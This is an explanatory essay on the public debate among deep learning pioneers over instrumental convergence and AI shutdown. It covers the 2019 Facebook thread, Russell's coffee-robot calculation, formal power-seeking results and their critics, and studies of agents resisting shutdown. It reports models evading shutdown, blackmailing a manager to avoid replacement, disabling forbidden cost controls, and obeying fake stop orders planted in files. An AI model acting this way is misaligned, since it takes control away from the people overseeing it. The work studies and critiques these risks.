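# Public disputes among deep learning pioneers over whether AI safety can wait for future designs

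## Who has been arguing about AI safety, where, and over what?

Since 2019 a small group of well-known AI researchers has argued in public about when to work on making advanced AI safe. Yann LeCun, who helped develop the neural networks now in use, holds that a dangerous AI would need a design nobody has yet, and that the people who find that design will also make it safe. If he is right, much safety research is premature, because it concerns machines whose workings nobody can yet describe. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell hold that the danger comes from how engineers already build AI. Engineers give a system a goal and keep improving its ability to reach it, they argue, but the goal never quite matches what people wanted. On this view waiting is harmful, because each more capable system has the same fault.

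### The terms

Suppose a family wants to fly to Lisbon and asks an AI system to find the lowest fare. The fare is the system's objective function (or objective), the quantity its makers built or trained it to maximize or, as here, minimize. A system that replies with a list of flights is only answering a question. One that uses a web browser and the family's credit card to choose and buy the tickets is an agent, an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Either system would probably be a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers usually train it further by trial and error to answer questions and carry out tasks.

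Suppose a family asks an AI agent to book the cheapest flight. The lowest fare might involve two changes and a night on an airport floor, which the family did not want but never thought to rule out. Booking it would be a small failure of alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want from it. The agent may also need access to the family's email, because the airline sends a confirmation code there. Getting that access is an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal, and it would be just as useful for most other errands. Russell and his allies worry about instrumental goals that are useful for a much wider range of tasks, such as staying switched on.

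In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio (2026) uses verbs like "pursue" as shorthand for how a system trained by trial and error behaves as if it were seeking whatever its training rewarded. This makes its behaviour predictable whether or not it experiences anything. The dispute is not about machine consciousness, although the word "sentient" appears in the article that set off the 2019 argument.

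### The people

LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Journalists call them the "godfathers" of AI. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, points out that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about the technology.

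In 2019 LeCun was a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Facebook (now Meta), whose software for choosing what users see was cited as evidence in the argument. He has since left the company and founded AMI Labs in Paris, which builds world models for industry (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). A world model is the part of a system that predicts what will happen if it takes a given action. LeCun thinks LLMs lack this kind of understanding. In Seoul in October 2026, he argued that outside mathematics and software development, present AI only reproduces knowledge that people have already gathered, and that robots will need an entirely new kind of system (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). AMI Labs is trying to build such a system. LeCun held this scientific view long before he founded the company, but he now also has a commercial reason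 to hold it.

Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News's *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany together awarded it CAN$300 million in September 2026, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). Bengio therefore also has a stake, though not a commercial one, because LawZero's claim on public money is stronger if the usual way of training AI is unsafe.

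Bengio writes in *'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026) that for years he told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find the fixes in time. He now attributes this to motivated reasoning, because he wanted to continue work he loved. His account is only about himself and does not show that LeCun reasons the same way.

Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, but not a deep learning pioneer. Much of his research concerns how machines should make decisions under uncertainty. His book *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019, just as the Facebook thread was drawing attention. In it, he asks researchers to stop building machines with fixed objectives.

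Anthony (Tony) Zador, LeCun's co-author in 2019, is a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State. Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist who leads work on AI ethics at IBM, took part in the thread and was more hopeful than Russell about alignment. Andrew Ng can fairly be called a pioneer because he co-founded the Google Brain team, which brought deep learning to industrial scale. He now teaches the subject online and invests in AI start-ups. He sides with LeCun on extinction risk.

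Two more people, who made their names outside deep learning, joined the dispute at the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. Max Tegmark, who debated alongside Bengio, is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI. Melanie Mitchell, who debated alongside LeCun, is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and has long criticized inflated claims about machine intelligence.

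### The thread of 2019

The quarrel between LeCun and Russell was already more than two years old when the thread began. LeCun had told the BBC that robots would not turn on people, because nobody would build them with human drives such as hunger or self-preservation. Russell told *Vanity Fair* that this was "simply and mathematically false", since a machine told to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if it is dead. The remark appeared in a long article by Maureen Dowd, which Fortune (2017) recommended on 27 March 2017 as part of *Vanity Fair*'s latest issue. In 2019 LeCun complained that Russell had called him stupid and pasted in the passage as proof. The passage does not contain that word, but it does quote Russell saying that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms".

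Zador and LeCun then published an opinion piece, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, in Scientific American, dated 26 September 2019. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in the history of our own species. Among primates, intelligence helped individuals gain status and reproduce. Natural selection also gave every organism an instinct to survive. In their view, AI systems have no such instinct because they have not been through natural selection, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.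 They would rather people worry about AI weapons, lost jobs and widening inequality.

This is a reasonable answer to the fear in the films that a machine will wake up and want power for its own sake. It leaves open whether a machine might seek power as a means to some harmless end, the point Russell made in 2017. The article calls the takeover scenario a distraction but gives no argument for postponing safety work.

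LeCun shared the piece on Facebook. A commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that power and survival are useful for almost any goal, and that LeCun had never addressed this point directly. The claim that very different final goals lead an agent to the same instrumental goals is called instrumental convergence. Russell joined in to support it with a small mathematical model of his coffee robot. Bengio asked LeCun to reply, then acted somewhat like a moderator, setting out each side's arguments before giving his own opinion.

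The discussion moved from drives to whether people can write good objectives and correct bad ones in time, and then to whether the question was worth asking yet. LeCun wrote that without the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". Russell answered that the worry applies to any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, which in his view covered nearly all existing AI. People could therefore see the problem, he argued, without knowing how a future system will work. Bengio's position in 2019 was between theirs. He thought that such machines were "not for tomorrow" but that it was not too early to start on the problem.

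### How good the record is

This Facebook thread survives mainly because Ben Pace copied it to the AI Alignment Forum, a website for researchers in the field, as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). The page is an edited transcript, since Pace tidied the formatting, corrected some typing errors and offered to make changes for anyone quoted. A second copy, Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, leaves out many contributors but includes an exchange missing from Pace's version, in which LeCun argues that heat and the speed of light limit how much computing fits into a given space. Its compiler probably worked at least partly from Facebook directly. Where the two copies overlap, the wording is almost identical.

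The dates are also fairly secure. An account called PennNETS (2019) shared LeCun's Twitter announcement of the article on 27 September, and Parlons Futur places the debate at the end of that month. The Next Web's press report, *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019), followed on 10 October. That report credits Pace's compilation, so it can't independently confirm the wording, but it does show how much of the text read within two weeks of the article. Neither copy gives the time of each comment, so the order of some replies is uncertain.

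The record of later exchanges varies in quality. The Munk Debate is on video, but much of the rest of the 2023 argument took place on social media, where authors can edit or delete their posts, and some of it is easiest to find in press reports. The best evidence for 2026 is Bengio's own essays. Hinton and LeCun have spoken mostly through interviewers, who choose what to print, and sometimes through translation. For instance, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) is a Chinese write-up of an English-language podcast, so it conveys the gist of Hinton's views but not his exact words. Three other press accounts supply entries in the table: Constantin's *'We're creating alien beings'* (2026), Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), and Kennedy's *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (2026).

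| Date | Exchange | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2019 | Zador and LeCun publish "Don't Fear the Terminator" | Full text in Scientific American |
| Late September to early October 2019 | LeCun, Zador, Russell, Bengio, Rossi and others argue on Facebook | Edited copy by Pace; partial copy by Parlons Futur |
| June 2023 | Munk Debate: Bengio and Tegmark against LeCun and Mitchell | Video |
| October 2023 | LeCun and Ng accuse AI companies of stoking fear to win favourable rules; Hinton objects | Social media posts; press reports |
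| August 2025 | Hinton wants AI with something like maternal instincts; LeCun wants submission to humans hard-wired | Press reports; LeCun's LinkedIn post |
| 11 September 2026 | Bengio traces the misbehaviour of AI agents to their training | Essay by Bengio |
| 1 October 2026 | LeCun dismisses extinction fears and blames poor engineering for recent incidents | Interview by Forlini |
| 8 October 2026 | Bengio asks safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies | Essay by Bengio |
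| 12 October 2026 | LeCun, in Seoul, calls AI takeover science fiction | Korean report by 박 |
| 16 October 2026 | Hinton answers criticism from Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and joins 400 scientists calling for a global AI containment body | Report by Constantin |
| November 2026 | Hinton repeats his warnings in Toronto and on British television | Reports by Field and Kennedy |

### Where the three laureates stood in autumn 2026

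The argument had intensified after an incident that July, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents, which he blamed on badly designed test environments. He said in Seoul that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building a jet.

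Hinton told Kennedy he saw a "significant chance" that AI could exterminate humanity. He wanted developers to prove their most advanced systems safe before release, as drug companies must.

Bengio believed humanity was losing control of AI. He expected agents' misbehaviour to grow more severe unless developers changed the principles they used to train their most advanced models.

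## Does almost any goal give a machine a reason to protect itself?

Russell's claim that a coffee-fetching robot has a reason to protect itself is the part of the dispute best suited to calculation. Researchers have since proved theorems about it, and philosophers have argued over how much the theorems matter.

### Russell's coffee robot

In the thread, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell put his case as a "toy MDP". A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that moves between states. In each state it chooses an action, which leads to new states with fixed probabilities, and some states carry a reward. Solving an MDP means finding the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that yields the most reward on average.

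Russell's robot gets a reward only for fetching the coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot can press a button that switches off the human. If the human has any chance of intervening, "however small", Russell wrote, the best policy for fetching coffee includes pressing that button.

He gave no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose a delivered coffee is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and p is the probability that the human switches the robot off before the coffee arrives. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it disables the human first, nothing can stop it and its expected reward is 1. When the human steps in one time in a hundred, those rewards are 0.99 and 1. An optimal policy takes the larger reward however small the difference, and the human's life isn't counted in either. The robot therefore has a reason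 to disable the human unless p is exactly zero.

Russell's point was that this calculation includes no fear, hatred or ambition. He said nobody could address the point because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

The mathematics is correct, but he left out the time it takes to press the button, and "however small" depends on it. In most MDPs a delayed reward counts for less, usually because it is multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma), slightly below 1, for every step of delay. If pressing the button takes one extra step, disabling the human is worth γ and the direct route is worth 1 − p. Disabling the human is then the better choice only if p is greater than 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, the human must be more than 1% likely to interfere; with γ at 0.9, more than 10%. Below that threshold the robot leaves the human alone, but only because of the delay. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the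 philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence named Sia whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Sia has no reason to hoard resources or improve her own mind, since either would delay the delivery.

Impatience is a poor safeguard against self-protection, however. If a robot discounts by 1% per second, coffee that is ten minutes away is worth about 1/400 as much as coffee now, and the robot would drop almost any long task for a small reward close at hand. A machine patient enough to be useful for an afternoon's work has to discount far less, so delaying its goal by a second to take a precaution would barely reduce the goal's value.

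### Zador's objection

Zador questioned whether switching off the human would be the robot's optimal solution. Unless the robot is omnipotent, he argued, killing humans exposes it to retaliation, perhaps from "protector robots" at least as well armed as itself. If it is omnipotent, it has endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Zador concluded that the scenarios in which killing all humans is the best plan are "probably close to a set of measure 0". In mathematics, a random pick will practically never land in such a set, just as a dart will practically never hit one exact point on a dartboard.

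The model can easily include retaliation. Let q be the probability that the attack fails and the robot is destroyed before it delivers the coffee. Disabling the human is then worth 1 − q, so it is the better choice only when q is below the shutdown risk p. If a clumsy robot's attacks fail one time in five and its risk of shutdown is 1%, attacking is worth 0.8 and leaving the human alone is worth 0.99, so it leaves the human alone. If the attack also takes a step, q has to be slightly lower. With p at 5% and γ at 0.99, it has to be below about 4%.

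So Zador was right that retaliation can reverse the answer, and for a coffee robot of 2019 it surely would have. But he gave no basis for "measure 0". If every pair of values for p and q is equally likely, q is below p half the time. That assumption is arbitrary, but Zador offered no other, and a set's measure is undefined without one. Also, q falls as robots become more capable, and p need not fall with it.

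Russell first responded sarcastically, thanking Zador for showing that 2 + 2 is not 4, because if one of the 2s were a 3 the answer would be different. He had solved the MDP he described, and Zador had described a different one. More importantly, Russell objected to the forcefield around the switch, which Zador had offered as a harmless alternative to murder. He wrote that a robot that stops anyone from ever switching it off is "one of the things we are trying to avoid". In his view, losing the ability to switch the robot off was itself the harm, and killing people was only one of several ways the robot could cause it.

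We can see this by adding a third plan to the model, in which the robot shields its switch and the attempt fails with probability s. Killing is now best only if q is smaller than both p and s, and leaving the switch alone is best only if p is smaller than both q and s. As more alternatives are added, killing is best less often, as Zador said, but so is leaving the switch alone. If all three probabilities are independent and equally likely to take any value, each plan is best a third of the time, so the robot interferes with human control in two cases out of three. With ten ways to interfere, it does so in ten cases out of eleven.

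Zador then offered a better analogy. He compared the killer robot to answering "642 and −638" when asked for two numbers that add up to 4, which is valid but hardly natural. He suggested that people think of killing first because they tend to resort to it themselves. But all the answers to his sum are equally good, so one may as well choose a natural one. The plans in an MDP differ in value, and an optimal policy chooses the best one, however odd it looks. His point would be stronger for a system that learned its plans by imitating people.

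### Is the motive temporary, or weak?

In reply, LeCun wrote mostly about safeguards, the "brakes" he thought any sane designer would include. Two of his remarks were about the motive for self-protection.

He wrote that once the robot has brought the coffee, "its self-preservation instinct disappears" and you can turn it off. This is true in the model, because no reward remains after delivery and the robot gains nothing by staying on. His point corrects Russell's statement in *Vanity Fair* that "any goal whatsoever" gives a machine a reason to preserve itself, since an errand gives such a reason only while it lasts. But people mainly want an off switch for when the machine is busy and doing something wrong, and turning the robot off after delivery does not undo the harm to anyone it disabled on the way.

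The motive also grows with the length of the job. Suppose the robot is to bring coffee every morning for a year, and each morning, before the coffee arrives, there is a 1% chance that somebody switches it off for good. If it leaves people alone, it can expect to deliver about 96 cups. If it spends the first morning disabling whoever might stop it, it delivers 364. The violent plan therefore gains more than 260 cups over the year, compared with a hundredth of a cup when the job is a single delivery. Elliot Olds's example in the thread, an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, has no end point. LeCun partly conceded this when he added that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. His point about the coffee applies only to short errands, and he was relying on safeguards for ongoing jobs.

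He also said that instrumental goals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". Otherwise, he asked, how could one explain why animals that live alone, such as orangutans, do not dominate others?

In the model, staying switched on increases the chance of coffee by p, so it is worth p times the value of the coffee. That is never more than the coffee itself and usually much less. A robot facing a 1% risk of shutdown would give up at most a hundredth of a cup to remove the risk. To that extent, LeCun was right. But when a human is already reaching for the switch, p is close to 1, and nearly the whole value of the goal depends on stopping them. Even a weak motive can cause harm if the robot has no other motive to outweigh it. Russell's robot has none, so it would resist shutdown even to gain a hundredth of a cup.

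Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that AI systems may want power to some extent without wanting it strongly enough to seek human extinction. They compare such systems to nation-states, which seek power but do not obliterate every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people who live elsewhere. This is a more defensible version of LeCun's claim, but it requires the machine to have at least a little concern for people, which Russell's robot lacks by definition.

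The orangutan example shows that an intelligent animal need not dominate others, which gives some reason to think one could build a machine like that. It does not show that instrumental drives are weaker than built-in ones, since dominance may simply bring little benefit to an animal that lives mostly alone. Orangutans also have a survival instinct. Finding out how strong the purely instrumental motive for self-protection is would require a creature without that instinct, and by Zador and LeCun's account evolution has not produced one.

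### From one goal to most goals

The coffee robot example involves a single goal. In the thread, Russell credited the older, more general claim that nearly all goals give a machine a reason to protect itself to Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist who published a paper on "basic AI drives" in 2008. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It plays no chess while it is off, so it should try to stay on. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew explains this to his friends without difficulty, but that adults at some of his lectures stood up, red in the face, and screamed.

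Omohundro's longer account, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is more careful. The robot's goal there is to win as many games as possible against good players, an ongoing task of the kind that LeCun's point about coffee does not cover. Omohundro also defines a drive as a tendency that a system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts" it. That condition is easy to omit, as Russell did in *Vanity Fair* when he said that a robot threatened on its way to the coffee is going to kill you.

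The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its standard form in 2012. He claimed it holds for a wide range of goals and situations and for many intelligent agents, but did not say how wide the range is or how many agents.

In the summer of 2019, Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, was trying to prove something more exact, but the Facebook thread took place a few months before his results were ready. He later called the debate confused because nobody in it saw that they should have been arguing about how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, given an environment and some beliefs about the machine's goal. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post of December 2019, frames resistance to shutdown this way. His criticism is fair to Russell, who gave one goal that leads to murder and left the others to intuition.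 It is a little hard on Zador, whose "measure 0" was at least a guess at a probability, even if he never said over what.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from an MDP with the rewards taken out, which leaves a map of states and the moves between them. Then they ask how the optimal policy changes as different rewards go in. They define the power of a state as the agent's average success from there over a range of possible goals:

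POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s, and E is the average over the possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s, which the agent cannot influence. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. In a state it can never leave, the agent gets that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, it gets the larger of two random rewards, which is 2/3 on average, so the position with a choice has more power.

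There are infinitely many goals, so they also have to define "most goals". They take any one assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of shuffling it. Imagine a robot that can end up switched off, in the kitchen, in the office or in the garden. Each goal gives these four outcomes the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Being off has the highest value in six of the 24 possible orders, and in the other 18 the robot does best by avoiding shutdown.

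Turner and colleagues consider the versions of any reward function, or any probability distribution over reward functions, that result from shuffling rewards among states. They prove that, for any single resting state, at least as many of these versions favour ending up somewhere else as favour ending up there. Programmers usually represent shutdown as one resting state with no way out, so optimal policies tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's score.

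The shutdown result applies to agents that maximize their average reward over endless time. A reward that comes only once, such as one for fetching a cup of coffee, has no effect on that average. The theorem therefore concerns machines with ongoing goals and does not refute LeCun's point about errands. A companion result does cover agents that discount the future, but it requires exact symmetries in the environment, a condition the paper acknowledges is hard to satisfy.

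Turner and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their proofs cover optimal policies in small, fully visible worlds, but even superhuman systems are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks the system can't see everything relevant. Counting shuffles gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight, although designers try to pick good ones. The paper's most alarming claim, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, is a conjecture. Turner has since warned that it is a mistake to think of rewards as a trained system's goals. Rewards change the system during training, but it may end up pursuing something else.

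### What the critics dispute

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, that many agents will in fact pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future. The fear of an AI takeover rests on the third claim, but Thorstad thinks arguments for convergence mostly support the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow similarly distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would be useful to most people, but most of them sensibly do not try to become one.

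Thorstad also thinks that results about shutdown answer the wrong question. They explain why it might be hard to stop a machine that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why it would try. This objection is stronger against Turner and colleagues than against Russell, whose robot did not set out to harm anyone and did so only because it could be switched off.

In one of his objections, Thorstad imagines that engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the machine does nothing except, say, count sheep, and from which it can never return. If the network is large enough, Dreamland has more places to end up than the rest of the world, so by the theorem most shuffled goals now favour going there. A sensible agent would probably regard all these states as much the same, in which case the number of states never told us much about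 what it would do. The less plausible alternative is that engineers could pacify an AI by telling it about Dreamland. The objection seriously weakens the counting argument, but it doesn't affect the coffee robot example, because a robot that wants coffee has no reason to go somewhere without any.

A further objection is that the agent could not easily have had the shuffled goals. Thorstad values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't luck that he has the values he does. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways of assigning the values that would make him do wrong, but it doesn't make any of them more likely. This argument is convincing for people, but for machines it depends on whether training instils decent values about as reliably as genes and upbringing do. Thorstad thinks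 even a highly imperfect training process could teach a superintelligent agent that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, which is close to what Russell and Bengio doubt.

Gallow asks Turner's question about probability and gets a different answer. If we know nothing about what Sia wants and treat her desires as a random draw, she is as likely to prefer one action as the other in any one-off choice between two. That seems to contradict the coffee robot example, where disabling the human is the better choice for any p above zero. The results differ because the goal of Russell's robot concerns only coffee, so a delivery is worth the same to it whether the human is left unharmed or disabled. Gallow lets Sia's desires cover everything about an outcome, including how it came about, so she may detest harming people as easily as she may enjoy it.

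In the coffee example, then, the harm comes from the robot's indifference to everything except coffee. Conceding this may not weaken Russell's case much, since he objects to fixed objectives because engineers write down a few of the things people care about and leave out the rest, which produces that sort of indifference. A random draw of desires over whole worlds is a poor model of how anyone builds a machine, but it does show that the danger cannot come from rationality alone.

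Gallow finds that some biases remain even when Sia's desires are drawn at random. She will lean towards actions that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, towards keeping her present desires. She will also lean towards choices that lead to more choices, which can make her risk death rather than protect herself. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she lives, she gets the same choice again. Many plans begin with a round of roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so if Sia settles on a plan in advance, she will probably play. Gallow adds that a bias can make one choice more likely than another without making it likely. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

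Other philosophers would grant Bostrom even less. Gallow found goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and that the leading accounts do not support the dangerous conclusion.

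Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim by filling in the gaps in Omohundro's argument. A destroyed agent has only one prospect, which is whatever happens in the world without it. A surviving agent can get roughly the same prospect by doing nothing, and it also has other options. Extra options never make the best available one worse, and for some goals they make it better. So an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to choose survival. If its options widen in every direction, it will almost certainly choose the wider set and accept at least some small risk to get it.

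However, it applies only when one set of options contains the other. A robot that has to injure someone to survive gives up every outcome in which nobody is hurt. Tarsney accepts that real choices nearly always involve such trade-offs. He also proves that no better measure of power can remove this difficulty when nothing is known about the agent's goals.

A case with three possible outcomes shows why. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the other two at 1 expects 1 from the first position and 4/5 from the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0 expects 1/2 from the first and 3/5 from the second, so it prefers the second. Which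 position gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals, but the theory was supposed to work without information about those goals.

Tarsney makes an exception for near-absolute power. An agent that can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is close to the best possible position for every goal, so the chance of such power will tempt most agents unless they already expect to do well or they would have to give up a great deal to try. In a world of many rivals, where no agent can hope for that much power and trying to get it is dangerous, convergence predicts rather little. Zador was picturing something like such a world, with watchful humans and armed protector robots, in which q is large, while Russell was worried about machines for which q is close to zero.

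## Do today's AI agents behave as that argument predicts?

In 2019 the coffee robot was only a thought experiment. Today's AI agents can read a notice of their own shutdown and act on it, and since 2025 researchers have sent them such notices many thousands of times. Some agents resist, at rates that depend heavily on the test. Researchers have found it harder to establish why agents resist than how often they do.

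### Palisade's shutdown tests

The best-known experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Thorstad describes the design in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). The researchers gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, a message warned the model that the next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

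In this version nobody had told the models to accept the shutdown. When Schlatter's team added an instruction to allow it, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. In other Palisade figures, reported in Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Grok 4's resistance instead rose from 93% to 97% under similarly strict wording. Small changes in the set-up evidently have a large effect on resistance. Palisade's researchers considered survival behaviour and unclear instructions as causes, but thought these "can't be the whole explanation".

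Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, suspected that unclear instructions explained nearly all of it. The team rebuilt the test and read the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out before each step. It applied a stricter standard than Palisade, counting any response other than running the command at once as a failure. Even when told to allow the shutdown, Gemini failed in 16% of 1,000 runs. In those runs it looked for a way to finish the maths or at least save its answers, and its reasoning usually raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

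The team then told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, and that the way to allow it was to keep running the command. Gemini now complied in all 1,000 runs, and two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, complied in all 500 of theirs. Compliance stayed at 100% when the researchers added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. All three models also complied every time when the researchers went back to the original wording but sent the shutdown order only after the model had handed in its answers.

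These results are strong evidence against a survival instinct, which should have appeared when the model faced deletion. Zador and LeCun were right about that for these models. The results are weaker evidence against Russell's argument, because his robot has no such instinct either and resists shutdown only to complete its task. Gemini's reasoning was much the same. The variant with the late shutdown order even matches LeCun's remark that the robot stops protecting itself once it has delivered the coffee. Unlike the robot, though, the models also tended to follow instructions, and a clear enough instruction outweighed the calculation in favour of resisting. This is somewhat reassuring, but somebody had to know in advance that shutdown would be the problem and how to word the exception.

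Thorstad has further reasons for thinking that Palisade's results provide little evidence about catastrophe. The experiment covered a single task, in which no model could do serious harm, and most of the resistance that remained despite the added instruction came from Grok 4.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

In Palisade's test the model had a task to protect. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also tested models without one. Its 2025 study placed sixteen models in a fictional company, where they could read the staff's emails. The emails showed that a manager was having an affair and planned to switch the AI off at 5 p.m. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the shutdown. In one variant, the models had no assigned goal and learned that their replacement would have the same priorities, but most still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that because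 they had served the company well, shutting them down must be bad for it.

An unfinished job can't explain this. But the plot is so neat that a model might take it for a test, or for a thriller with an obvious next scene. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from the same study that shows how much this could matter. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55.1% of the time when it wrote that it believed the events were real, and 6.5% of the time when it wrote that they were a test.

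*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. The reviewers judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", which rates the quality of the evidence, not the size of the risk. None of the studies gave good grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. Three of the six reviewers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, so they are unlikely to have rated the evidence low out of sympathy with LeCun.

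### Tests on more ordinary work

Later experiments use less dramatic situations. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-style tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the agent has to save the results of a long computation before a cost-control system ends it. The agent may export the results or ask for more time, but in most versions the rules forbid it to disable the controls. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those cases. When the researchers blocked the approved route, leaving only the shortcut, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

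That increase fits Russell's argument, because an agent that puts its task first should break a rule when nothing else will work. But in most of the blocked runs the agents did not take the shortcut, so completing the task was not their overriding goal.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested whether agents stop when interrupted. They took recordings of agents at work, cut them off at various points and inserted an order to stop. Agents could check a digital signature to confirm the order came from a trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, agents failed to stop in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real software developers.

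The researchers also ran tests without the signature check, and others in which they hid a fake order in a file the agent had to read. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
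| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

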